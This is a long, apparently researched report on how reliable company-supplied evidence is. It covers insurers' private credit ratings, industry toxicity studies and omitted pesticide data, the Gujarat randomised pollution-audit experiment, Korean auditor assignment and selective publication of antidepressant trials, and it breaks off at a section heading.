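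Insurers increasingly use private-letter ratings, which agencies give to the parties to a deal but do not publish. Insurers' holdings of bonds with these ratings grew from $46 billion in 2018 (1.5% of their bond portfolios) to $481 billion in 2025 (12.2%). Smaller agencies do most of this work. According to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor, the three large agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while specialised firms rated about 2,000 in 2019 and about 7,000 in 2023.

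Private ratings remove one of the few checks that worked before 2008. Investors in mortgage securities could see a published rating and demand more interest if they distrusted it. Outsiders can't see a private rating, and the insurer that does see it benefits from a high grade, which lowers the capital it must hold.

In June 2026 Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia University published a study comparing privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade. They found that the privately rated bonds were "twice as likely to impair", meaning to suffer a lasting loss of value, yet agencies downgraded them less often. They also found that insurers more exposed to a 2021 change in NAIC rules increased their use of private ratings, particularly for riskier bonds, as one would expect if they were seeking lower capital requirements. Columbia Business School summarised the study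 in *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026).

Within days, KBRA, a rating agency with a stake in this market, published a rebuttal, *Private Credit* (2026), whose subtitle calls the matter "Much Ado About Nothing". The study gives KBRA some support on the scale of the problem. The researchers estimated that if privately rated bonds carried the same charges as comparable public ones, insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital, which is less than 1% of the value of the privately rated bonds. But these bonds have not been through a long recession, and losses on mortgage securities also looked small until house prices fell.

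In August 2024 the NAIC adopted a possible remedy by giving its Securities Valuation Office the power to review and challenge a rating that the office does not consider a reasonable measure of risk. Insurers can contest a challenge, and regulators make the final decision. KBRA's *Private Credit* notes that the NAIC planned to begin in January 2026 but postponed the start. The NAIC expects "very limited use" of the power, in only the most egregious cases. Even rare challenges could make agencies more careful if the office has enough information to recognise a bad rating.

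It has often lacked that information. Insurers are supposed to file a report explaining each private rating, but at the end of 2024 a very large number of ratings had none. In August 2025 the NAIC (2025) considered a rule that would end a bond's exemption if the report did not arrive within 90 days of a new rating decision. Since January 2026 a separate NAIC working group has been responsible for vetting the rating agencies. The framework for this vetting was still being developed when JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup* described it.

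The dispute has since widened. In September 2026 the NAIC defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). That same month, Rodriguez reported on new checks on the ratings and valuation of insurers' private credit in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (2026). On 27 October, St. Clair reported in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (2026) that life insurers were resisting a proposed change to the capital rules for securities backed by pools of loans.

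## How reliable are the toxicity studies that chemical companies submit?

The toxicity studies that companies submit probably record accurately, in most cases, what happened to the animals. Their interpretations of the results are less reliable, and regulators often can't tell whether they have received every study. There are documented cases of each kind of failure, but nobody knows how common most of them are, because companies publish few of these studies and outsiders have re-examined only a handful.

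### How a rat study becomes a safety limit

EPA tells pesticide companies which studies it needs and publishes guidelines on how to run them. According to EPA's *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration*, acute tests measure harm soon after a short exposure, subchronic tests cover repeated exposure over a limited period, and long-term cancer tests follow animals for most of their lives. EPA can demand additional studies, and a company can ask EPA to waive a required study by giving a scientific reason.

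The company sometimes runs the studies in its own laboratory but usually hires a commercial one, which doses the animals, analyses the data and writes the report. In the European Union, the company then submits a dossier of studies and summaries. One member state evaluates it, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) collects comments and organises an expert review, and the European Commission decides with the member states.

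The regulator looks for the highest dose that caused no harm and typically divides it by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. Suppose a laboratory gives groups of rats 0, 10, 25 or 100 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight each day. If only the top dose causes harm, the highest harmless dose is 25 and the limit for people is 0.25. If the rats on 25 milligrams also move less than normal, and the reviewer counts that as harm, the limit falls to 0.10. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every number in the report and still set different limits, because one thinks the pesticide reduced the rats' movement and the other attributes the difference to chance.

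Much of the best evidence about company studies concerns tests for developmental neurotoxicity (harm to the developing brain). A laboratory doses female rats during pregnancy and nursing, then measures their offspring's brains and tests their movement, learning and reaction to sudden noise. EPA has made many of its reviews public, so outsiders can compare a laboratory's conclusions with the agency's.

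### Fabrication at Industrial Bio-Test

In the 1970s, investigators uncovered fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois, then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. IBT had run about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all those done in private American laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (2023). The two historians worked from internal documents that emerged in lawsuits. Both have been expert witnesses against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, which is a reason for caution about how they interpret Monsanto's motives.

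Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, described wild rats getting into the animal rooms and chewing the feet of the caged rats. Dead rats decomposed too far for a pathologist to learn anything from them, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. Smith also testified that his supervisor, Paul Wright, made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats.

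Monsanto had hired IBT in 1969 to test PCBs, chemicals used in electrical equipment, paints and plastics. When one study came out worse than Monsanto had hoped, the company sent cleaner samples and had IBT repeat some of the work to try to find a higher safe dose. Removing an impurity is a legitimate reason to repeat a test if the regulator sees both results. A change to IBT's conclusions in 1975 is harder to defend. IBT's draft report called one PCB "slightly tumorigenic", but a Monsanto manager asked IBT to write that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT agreed.

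Wright had worked for Monsanto before he joined IBT, and he returned to Monsanto in 1972. In July 1977 IBT's president told Monsanto executives that he guessed the problems with its long-term rat studies amounted to fraud. Monsanto promoted Wright that year. It later paid $1.4 million for his legal defence and insisted that he was innocent.

The criminal case centred on an antibacterial ingredient in soap. Prosecutors alleged that IBT had under-reported animal deaths and claimed that animals tested for much shorter periods were part of a two-year study. EPA (1983) announced that in October 1983 a federal court in Chicago had found Wright and two other former IBT officials guilty of fraud and making false statements.

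Reports differ on how many IBT studies were invalid. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (July 1983) reported that EPA had rejected 801 IBT tests on 140 chemicals. Common Dreams' *“Poison Papers” Snapshot* (2017), an advocacy article, cites an EPA meeting where officials accepted that more than 80% of the laboratory's results were invalid, and gives a figure of more than 90% by 1983.

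None of these is a count of fabricated studies. According to a page that appears to come from EPA's summary of its review, the agency treated some studies as invalid because the company had chosen not to audit them. In 1982, EPA also stopped checking short-term IBT studies as part of the review, so a percentage based on the review may not represent all of the laboratory's studies.

After discovering the fraud, EPA still did not know whether the pesticides were safe, and it mostly left them on the market while companies replaced the studies. In April 1982 the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and the Natural Resources Defense Council complained that about 200 pesticides registered on the basis of IBT studies were still in use, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982). The following summer, seven years after the FDA first noticed inconsistent data, EPA gave the makers of 34 pesticides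 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to do so.

### What good records can and cannot show

EPA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in November 1983, within weeks of the verdicts. An inspector who asked for the original weighing records would have had a good chance of catching Wright, because no such records existed. The rules did not end all fabrication. In 1991 EPA announced that it was investigating a Texas laboratory accused of falsifying data that companies had used to win pesticide approvals.

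Investigators in the 1970s found selective reporting of some results as well as bad record-keeping, according to a later account in the Federal Register (1999). Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules require a laboratory to write and archive a final report even if it stops a study early, but they have no specific mechanism to ensure that a regulator receives the report. Inspectors can see lists of a laboratory's studies, and an agency could compare these lists with the studies in a company's application.

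GLP also leaves most scientific judgements to the laboratory and the sponsor. If IBT had counted every tumour correctly, an inspector checking its records might not have objected to the wording Monsanto wanted.

EPA's grades suggest how often studies have other weaknesses. Mangas, Spilioti and colleagues (2025), in *European Food Safety Authority database for in vivo developmental neurotoxicity studies*, collected EPA's reviews of 104 studies. EPA found that 28 fully met the guidelines, accepted another 67 that fell short in some respect, and judged nine unacceptable.

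Common problems with such studies include poorly trained technicians, missing details about methods and the lack of a positive control, a test with a substance known to be harmful that shows whether the laboratory can detect harm. EPA can still use a study it grades as unacceptable, as it did with one on the insecticide lambda-cyhalothrin when deciding on an extra safety factor for children.

These grades partly support the companies, since most of the studies were usable and EPA did find faults in them. But a reviewer who finds a fault may still have to choose between using a weak study and having none. Regulators can make up for missing data by setting a stricter limit, which also gives the company a reason to run a better test. For example, studies of the insecticide acetamiprid lacked acceptable measurements of learning, movement and brain structure, and EFSA's *Statement on the testing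 strategy and timelines* (2025) records a proposal to make the usual safety margin five times larger.

### What the chlorpyrifos data showed

Farmers have used the insecticide chlorpyrifos widely on food crops. In 1998 a commercial laboratory finished a developmental neurotoxicity study in rats for the insecticide's maker, using doses of 0.3, 1 and 5 milligrams per kilogram a day. The laboratory reported no effects on the offspring's brains or behaviour at the two lower doses. At the highest dose the offspring had smaller brains, but their mothers were also ill. The laboratory attributed the smaller brains to poor nutrition rather than to direct damage by the insecticide.

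Twenty years later, in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (2018), Mie, Rudén and Grandjean re-examined the raw data, which they had obtained under freedom of information law. The laboratory had supported its explanation by averaging the changes across all the brain regions it had measured. An average can hide damage to a single region, so Mie and colleagues compared each region with the weight of the whole brain. In 11-day-old rats on the two lower doses, the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, was 8% to 11% smaller in height relative to brain weight than in untreated rats.

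This is good evidence that the laboratory's conclusion was too confident, but weaker evidence that low doses damage the brain. There were only six animals of each sex at each dose. The laboratory had also measured nine brain dimensions, and the researchers focused on the cerebellum after seeing signs of an effect in published summaries. If nine independent measurements each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. But the differences were highly statistically significant and appeared in both sexes at both doses, so chance does not easily explain them.

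A more basic problem is that the laboratory failed to detect any behavioural effect in rats given lead as a positive control, although lead is known to harm the developing brain. Its finding that chlorpyrifos did not affect behaviour therefore gives a regulator very little reassurance.

The study's design probably also made harm harder to find. Much of a rat's brain growth happens after birth, at a stage equivalent to late pregnancy in humans. The laboratory kept dosing the mothers during this period, but only a small fraction of the insecticide reached the pups through milk. A regulator could have learned this from another study by the same sponsor.

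The EPA had noticed some of these problems. One of its reviewers called the averaging an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data", yet the agency apparently did not ask for a correction. Mie and colleagues suggest that the amount of material may have been part of the reason. For the EU review under way when they wrote, the company had submitted 100 unpublished studies, probably tens of thousands of pages in total.

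Mie and colleagues also obtained a 2015 study of a related insecticide, chlorpyrifos-methyl. Half of its 80 cerebellum measurements were missing, and the laboratory explained only 40% of the gaps.

An experiment that Dow Chemical funded in 1972 shaped the limits for chlorpyrifos for decades. EPA used it to derive a harmless dose of 0.03 milligrams per kilogram a day. Sheppard and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment in 2020 and found that the original calculation may have left out some baseline data, according to the 2026 review *Chlorpyrifos and Chlorpyrifos-Oxon*. Including those data would have roughly halved the harmless dose, to 0.014 milligrams or less.

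The weight a regulator gives company studies can matter more than any single error in them. In 2016 EPA scientists relied on studies of exposed children to recommend a limit for the insecticide chlorpyrifos of at most 0.002 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The EU limit at the time, based on a company's rat study, was 1 microgram, at least 500 times higher. The EU has since withdrawn its approval of chlorpyrifos.

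### Nine studies that Europe did not receive

To find out how often companies leave out studies, a regulator needs a list of studies from another source. Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, checked studies that companies had submitted to the EPA against European dossiers. They found 35 developmental neurotoxicity studies of pesticides whose latest European dossiers they could read. Nine of the studies (26%) were missing from those dossiers, and none of the nine dossiers gave a reason.

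EU law does not routinely require this kind of study, but a company that has done one must include it in the dossier or justify leaving it out.

| Pesticide | Sponsor of the study | Effect in offspring noted by regulators | Consequence in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta | Delayed sexual development | Stricter safety limits |
| Buprofezin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ethoprophos | Bayer | Abnormal movement at every dose | Contributed to refusal of renewal |
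| Fenamidone | Bayer | Lower weight at the top dose | Possible |
| Fenamiphos | Bayer | Reduced enzyme activity at the top dose | None |
| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha | Delayed sexual development | Possible |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta | Reduced movement at the two higher doses | Possible |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta | Changes in brain measurements at every dose | Stricter hazard classification |
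| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical | Lower weight at the two higher doses | Possible |

Regulators can go years without receiving a relevant study, as happened with the pesticide abamectin. Syngenta reported a toxicity study in 2005 and repeated it in 2007 because some of the brain measurements were unreliable, but it submitted neither version when the EU first approved abamectin. In 2016 a group of other companies applied to renew the approval, and their dossier did not mention the studies. Austrian officials then requested them from Syngenta. EFSA used the results to set stricter limits, which meant restricting or ending some uses, such as on apples.

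In several of these cases, the sponsor and the applicant were different companies, and Mie and Rudén could not tell whether the sponsor had failed to mention a study or the applicant had failed to pass it on. Ethoprophos is a doubtful example of concealment because European officials had already evaluated the ethoprophos study in 2005, though they did not notice the behavioural effects that a reviewer for the EPA had found. A new owner's 2016 renewal dossier lacked the study but included seven others on reproduction and development.

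Bayer rejected the accusation in its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, saying that it had always complied with EU law and that none of its three studies contained information that could have changed an assessment. Two of them were finished after it had submitted its original dossiers, and it said it had told EU authorities that the third existed. It had later sold all three pesticides and given the buyers the studies. *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (Lawler, 2023) reported that Syngenta said it had complied with all EU and Swiss data requests and had designed its studies to meet American requirements.

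The companies have a point about fenamiphos, since European regulators eventually saw the study and it changed nothing. The dispute is about who should decide whether a study matters. Bayer argues that after submitting a dossier, a company has to report new results only if they suggest that the pesticide no longer meets the conditions for approval. That lets the company judge its own evidence. In six of the nine cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's conclusion with a regulator's. In four of those six, the regulator concluded that harm began at a lower dose than the laboratory had said. In another, the two agreed on the dose, but the regulator identified a more serious effect.

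The study of glyphosate-trimesium, a form of glyphosate no longer sold in Europe, used the same four doses as the rat example above. Movement fell by 45% to 72% in 14-day-old rats on the two higher doses. The laboratory dismissed this as incidental and put the highest harmless dose at 25 milligrams, while EPA put it at 10. In an earlier commentary, *What you don’t know can still hurt you* (2022), Mie and Rudén argued that the applicants should have given EFSA the study when they sought to renew the approval of other forms of glyphosate, because the glyphosate itself might have caused the effect, although the other component, trimesium, might also have caused it. The European Chemicals Agency later confirmed the effect but said it could not rule out impurities as the cause. Mie and Rudén believe the agency mistook water in the sample for an impurity.

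The 26% figure is a useful warning but a poor estimate of how often companies withhold studies in general. It may be too low, because the method can't detect a study withheld from both the EU and the United States, or too high, because companies may be more likely to omit studies that European law does not routinely require. Mie and Rudén say they do not know the companies' reasons. Showing that bad results made omission more likely would require comparing the nine missing studies with the 26 submitted ones.

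Companies do sometimes volunteer unfavorable results. In January 2021 Bayer told EU regulators that trifluoroacetic acid, which forms when some pesticides break down, had harmed the development of unborn rabbits, according to EFSA's *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance flurochloridone*.

Companies must notify EFSA of new studies, but only those begun since March 2021. Of the 318 chemical pesticides approved in the EU when Mie and Rudén wrote, only four had first been approved in the previous five years. Companies generally don't repeat existing studies when they renew an approval, so regulators will depend on older studies for many years.

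### Who wrote the glyphosate review?

Companies can also influence the published literature that regulators, courts and journalists read alongside the official file. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, scientists from outside Monsanto. The review concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, did not pose a health risk to people.

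Internal Monsanto emails that became public in 2017, during lawsuits by cancer patients, cast doubt on who had written the 2000 review. In a 2015 email, a Monsanto scientist suggested that the company could save money by writing a new paper itself and having outside experts edit and sign it. He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. The review's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto scientists for their help, but the company denied ghostwriting it.

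The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Its editor cited doubts about the authors' independence, the undisclosed role of Monsanto employees and the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusions about cancer.

The retraction means that readers should not have counted the review as an independent opinion. Someone who read Monsanto's studies and then found that three outside scientists agreed with them would have seen much the same evidence twice. The retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer.

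The retraction did not change regulators' positions. EPA, which has concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in people, said it had never relied on the article. The EU had renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2023 for ten years. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The Western Producer noted at the time that many regulators had reached different conclusions.

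### Do company-funded studies find less harm?

In a 2005 review of low-dose studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes found that 94 of 104 government-funded animal studies reported significant effects, compared with none of 11 industry-funded studies. If the industry studies had been as likely as the others to find an effect, the chance that all 11 would find none would be less than one in a billion.

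The difference is real, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that many of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat that responds poorly to hormone-like chemicals. That would make the industry's tests more likely to miss harm. But vom Saal was a prominent researcher on the harms of bisphenol A, and academic studies have their own weaknesses. They often use few animals, and a university scientist who finds no effect may never publish the result. Published studies would then make academic laboratories seem to find harm more often than they do.

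*Chlorpyrifos and Chlorpyrifos-Oxon* reports that assessments before a chemical goes on sale typically include only 13% to 15% of published academic toxicity studies. Some of these exclusions are sensible, because a reviewer can't check a study that omits its raw data or methods. But a regulator that prefers studies with complete records will also tend to prefer company-funded studies.

Comparing how the laboratory and the regulator interpreted results from the same rats avoids many of these problems. In the six cases that Mie and Rudén could check, the regulator never took a more favourable view than the laboratory. That is consistent with bias in favour of the sponsor, but it could also reflect deliberate caution by regulators. Six cases drawn from missing studies are also too few to establish a general rule.

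Company studies can still provide strong evidence of harm. In *Neonicotinoid pesticides*, Sass, Donley and Freese (2024) used unpublished manufacturers' studies to argue that five common insecticides may damage the developing brain. All three work for campaign groups, and Sass is the critic who called the industry's safety data biased. Her use of industry studies here is consistent with that criticism, because a test that favours the sponsor is more convincing when it finds harm than when it finds none.

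### Chemicals that nobody had to test

Pesticides are among the most thoroughly tested chemicals. But the original Toxic Substances Control Act did not generally require makers of industrial chemicals to test their products, and EPA rarely ordered tests. According to GAO, the agency announced in March 1982 that it would try to negotiate voluntary testing with industry where possible instead of requiring it.

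Since the 2016 reform, EPA has been able to order a test when it needs the data to assess a chemical, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. But the law still does not require a standard set of toxicity tests for every new chemical, whereas the pesticide rules do require one for active ingredients.

The old law did require companies to report information suggesting a substantial risk. This requirement could work poorly, as it did for PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and stain-resistant products. In 2004 EPA accused DuPont of failing for more than 20 years to report what it had learned about one of them, PFOA. The company had found in 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and it later found the chemical in local drinking water. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. In 2006 3M, which had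 made PFOA and related chemicals, agreed to pay about $1.5 million over 244 alleged violations of the law, including late reports of studies on PFAS.

Testing rules alone would not have solved this problem, because both companies already had the information. EPA could not ask about a blood sample it did not know DuPont had taken, just as the FAA could not ask about Boeing's simulator test.

### The case for company studies

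*How Protective to the Environment is the Pesticide Risk Assessment*, by Moore, McCarroll-Butler and colleagues (2021), is a detailed defence of relying on company studies. Four of its six authors worked for Syngenta and the other two for a consultancy. Like the former Dow toxicologist James Bus, they cite laboratory inspections and the 100 or more studies required for each pesticide, including at least 80 toxicity studies. Developing and registering a new pesticide can take 11 years and typically costs the company $286 million. The EPA also publishes its draft risk assessments for comment and reviews each pesticide about every 15 years.

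The large number of tests makes it hard for a company to hide a poison that harms several organs in several species, because the company would have to corrupt or withhold many studies. The tests offer less protection against an effect that only one kind of study can detect, such as subtle damage to a developing brain. If that study is badly designed or missing, the other 99 may not reveal the problem.

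Reviewers can also check a company's work against public test guidelines. For fenamidone, EPA had asked Bayer for a developmental study in a particular strain of rat because earlier tests had found effects on brain weight in that strain. Bayer used a different strain, and EPA asked it to repeat part of the study. The reviewer caught the substitution because they knew the earlier results and understood why the strain mattered.

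Regulators benefit from the detailed records in company studies only if they have staff who can check them. In July 2025 EPA announced it would close its Office of Research and Development, which ran laboratories and did many of the agency's own assessments of toxic chemicals. EPA planned to move some of the work to a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, and had already said it would add more than 100 scientific and technical staff to its chemicals programme.

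EPA kept some scientific capacity, and its pesticide and chemicals offices still review the files companies submit. The National Toxicology Program and universities can also test some chemicals independently. More reviewers may help EPA with its backlog of new chemicals. But a scientist who has run a difficult animal test may be better at noticing when someone else has run it badly, and fewer people at EPA will have that experience if its laboratories shrink.

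The research office also built ToxRefDB, a database of animal toxicity studies. Mie and Rudén used it and other collections of EPA records to identify the studies missing from European dossiers.

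## Which arrangements have made company-supplied evidence more truthful?

The best-tested arrangement is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, and to recheck a sample of the auditors' work. In a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, this combination cut false reports of compliance with pollution limits by 80%. Under American drug regulation, companies still pay for their own trials, but the FDA sees the plan of each trial in advance and the patients' data afterwards.

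### Factories that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each year, highly polluting factories had to hire a certified private auditor, who visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so an auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

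But the factory still chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that properly auditing a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories said they paid 24,000 on average, and some audit reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

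### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. By lot, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one for 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
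3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Checking even one reading in five deters auditors from inventing results, because they take many readings. If an auditor invents ten, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that a back-checker will re-measure at least one. A single mismatch proves little because pollution varies from week to week, but that variation doesn't explain readings that are consistently lower than the back-checks.

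Near the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of factories under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but these back-checks found 59% over it. Even if every factory the auditors failed was over the limit, 52 of every 93 they passed were over it too. A pass therefore lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best, which made it almost useless as evidence of compliance.

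| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Chance of a violation after a passing reading, at best | 34% | 8% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found true readings spread widely on both sides of the limit, which rules out innocent explanations for the cluster of auditors' readings just under it, such as factories cleaning up exactly as much as the law demanded. Auditors even reported narrow passes for some very clean factories, probably because that cost less than measuring.

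Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory had not hired it. So the reform changed how existing firms reported, rather than just bringing in more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still reported far more readings just within the limit than the back-checkers found.

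### Cleaner factories, up to a point

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to cut pollution, even when reports were accurate.

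The size of the improvement is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the estimated improvement, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those factories had long records of violations.

They also tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 and benefits of about $7,300 per factory. They call these numbers far from definitive, and the cost of cutting pollution includes only equipment.

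### Which part did the work?

Nobody knows which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

Reported pollution at these factories had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. The factories are unlikely to have all become dirtier that season, so the auditors were probably reporting more honestly to earn the bonus. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks help, because auditors in the old system reported more accurately when someone had recently re-measured one of their factories.

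Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, and back-checks are weaker when factories can still hire auditors known for leniency. This argument is persuasive, but it is not an experimental result, and a government that copies only the cheapest part can't expect the 80% reduction.

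In a sceptical blog post, gulzar05 (2015) called the result obvious and the old system a straw man, since some Indian states already assigned independent inspectors at random to small public works. The objection has some force, because the old audits were so poor that almost any serious reform would have looked good by comparison. The gain would probably be smaller where auditors already do honest work. Still, gulzar05 credited the experiment with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

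### Assigned auditors after Gujarat

The board adopted much of the new system. J-PAL, the research network the experimenters belong to, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that in March 2015 the board introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random, so officials can't choose them either. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the evaluation, lists the fixed fee and the back-checks among the reforms but does not mention pay for accuracy. Neither organisation gives figures on the accuracy of the statewide audits. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the results might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

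No one appears to have repeated the full experiment elsewhere. India's 2025 national rules adopt only parts of it. Auditors must have no ties to the companies they audit, and Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a randomised process will assign the projects. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. State pollution boards had 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant, so it is unclear whether they have enough staff to act on honest reports. By June 2026 the government had made third-party audits mandatory for industries, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

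South Korea has tried assignment on a much larger scale, in financial auditing. After an accounting fraud of 5.7 trillion won at Daewoo Shipbuilding, it required large companies that had chosen their own auditors for six years to accept a government-assigned one for the next three. The company still pays. This is close to the scheme for rating agencies that the US Senate voted for in 2010, and the results are mixed:

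- Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, studied an older Korean practice of assigning auditors to selected companies and found no improvement.
- *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that under the newer scheme audit quality fell on average. It rose only at companies that had kept the same auditor for at least six years beforehand.
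- *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025), in the same issue of the same journal, found that quality improved, especially where auditors put in more work, and declined once the assignment ended.
- Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, also linked the scheme to better reporting.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. In Gujarat, a technician could go back and sample the same pipe. Researchers can't re-measure a company's profit that way, so they use indirect signs of quality, such as how much of the profit depends on managers' discretion. Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports another explanation from Korean companies, that any benefit comes from replacing the auditor, whoever picks the new one. The finding about long-serving auditors is consistent with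 this.

A survey by the companies' association found that the average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. Ji also reports, in *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*, the accountants' reply that audits had become longer and the hourly fee was slightly lower in 2020 than in 2010. These claims can both be true, and fees that were too low to pay for a proper audit, as in Gujarat, would have to rise under any serious reform.

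Licensing auditors without changing who hires them has a worse record. Verra, the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits, approves the auditors who validate its projects, but the project developers select and pay them. Coglianese and Giles examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their climate benefits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects. Because a busy auditor is counted after a single bad project, the figure does not mean that 64% of auditors are usually wrong, but it does make it hard to attribute the problem to a few firms.

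### The same drug trials in two records

Antidepressants allow an unusually clean comparison because there are two records of the same companies' trials, one at the FDA and one in medical journals. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, and specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results of that analysis with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

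Turner, Matthews and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients in total, and searched for the matching journal articles (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's view | Not published |
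|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) were positive, whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) positive. Eleven trials that the FDA considered unsuccessful appeared as positive in the journals. In each of these, the planned main result was not statistically significant, and the article featured a more favourable result instead. Nine of the articles left out the planned main result. Overall, the drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

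This is strong evidence that a regulator can learn the truth from studies that an interested party paid for. The FDA had a list of the trials and the plan for each, so it could notice when a trial was missing or a result had been switched. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap was due to the companies and how much to journal editors rejecting dull results. The comparison also did not test whether the trials were well designed. The FDA approved all 12 drugs even with the complete file, though the file may have given it a more realistic idea of how well they worked.

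Later antidepressant trials were reported somewhat more accurately. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found that journals reported 7 of 15 negative trials of newer antidepressants in line with the FDA's conclusions, compared with all 15 positive ones. Public registration may have contributed to the improvement, but journals' policies and researchers' habits also changed over the same years.

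### How well companies obey trial registration

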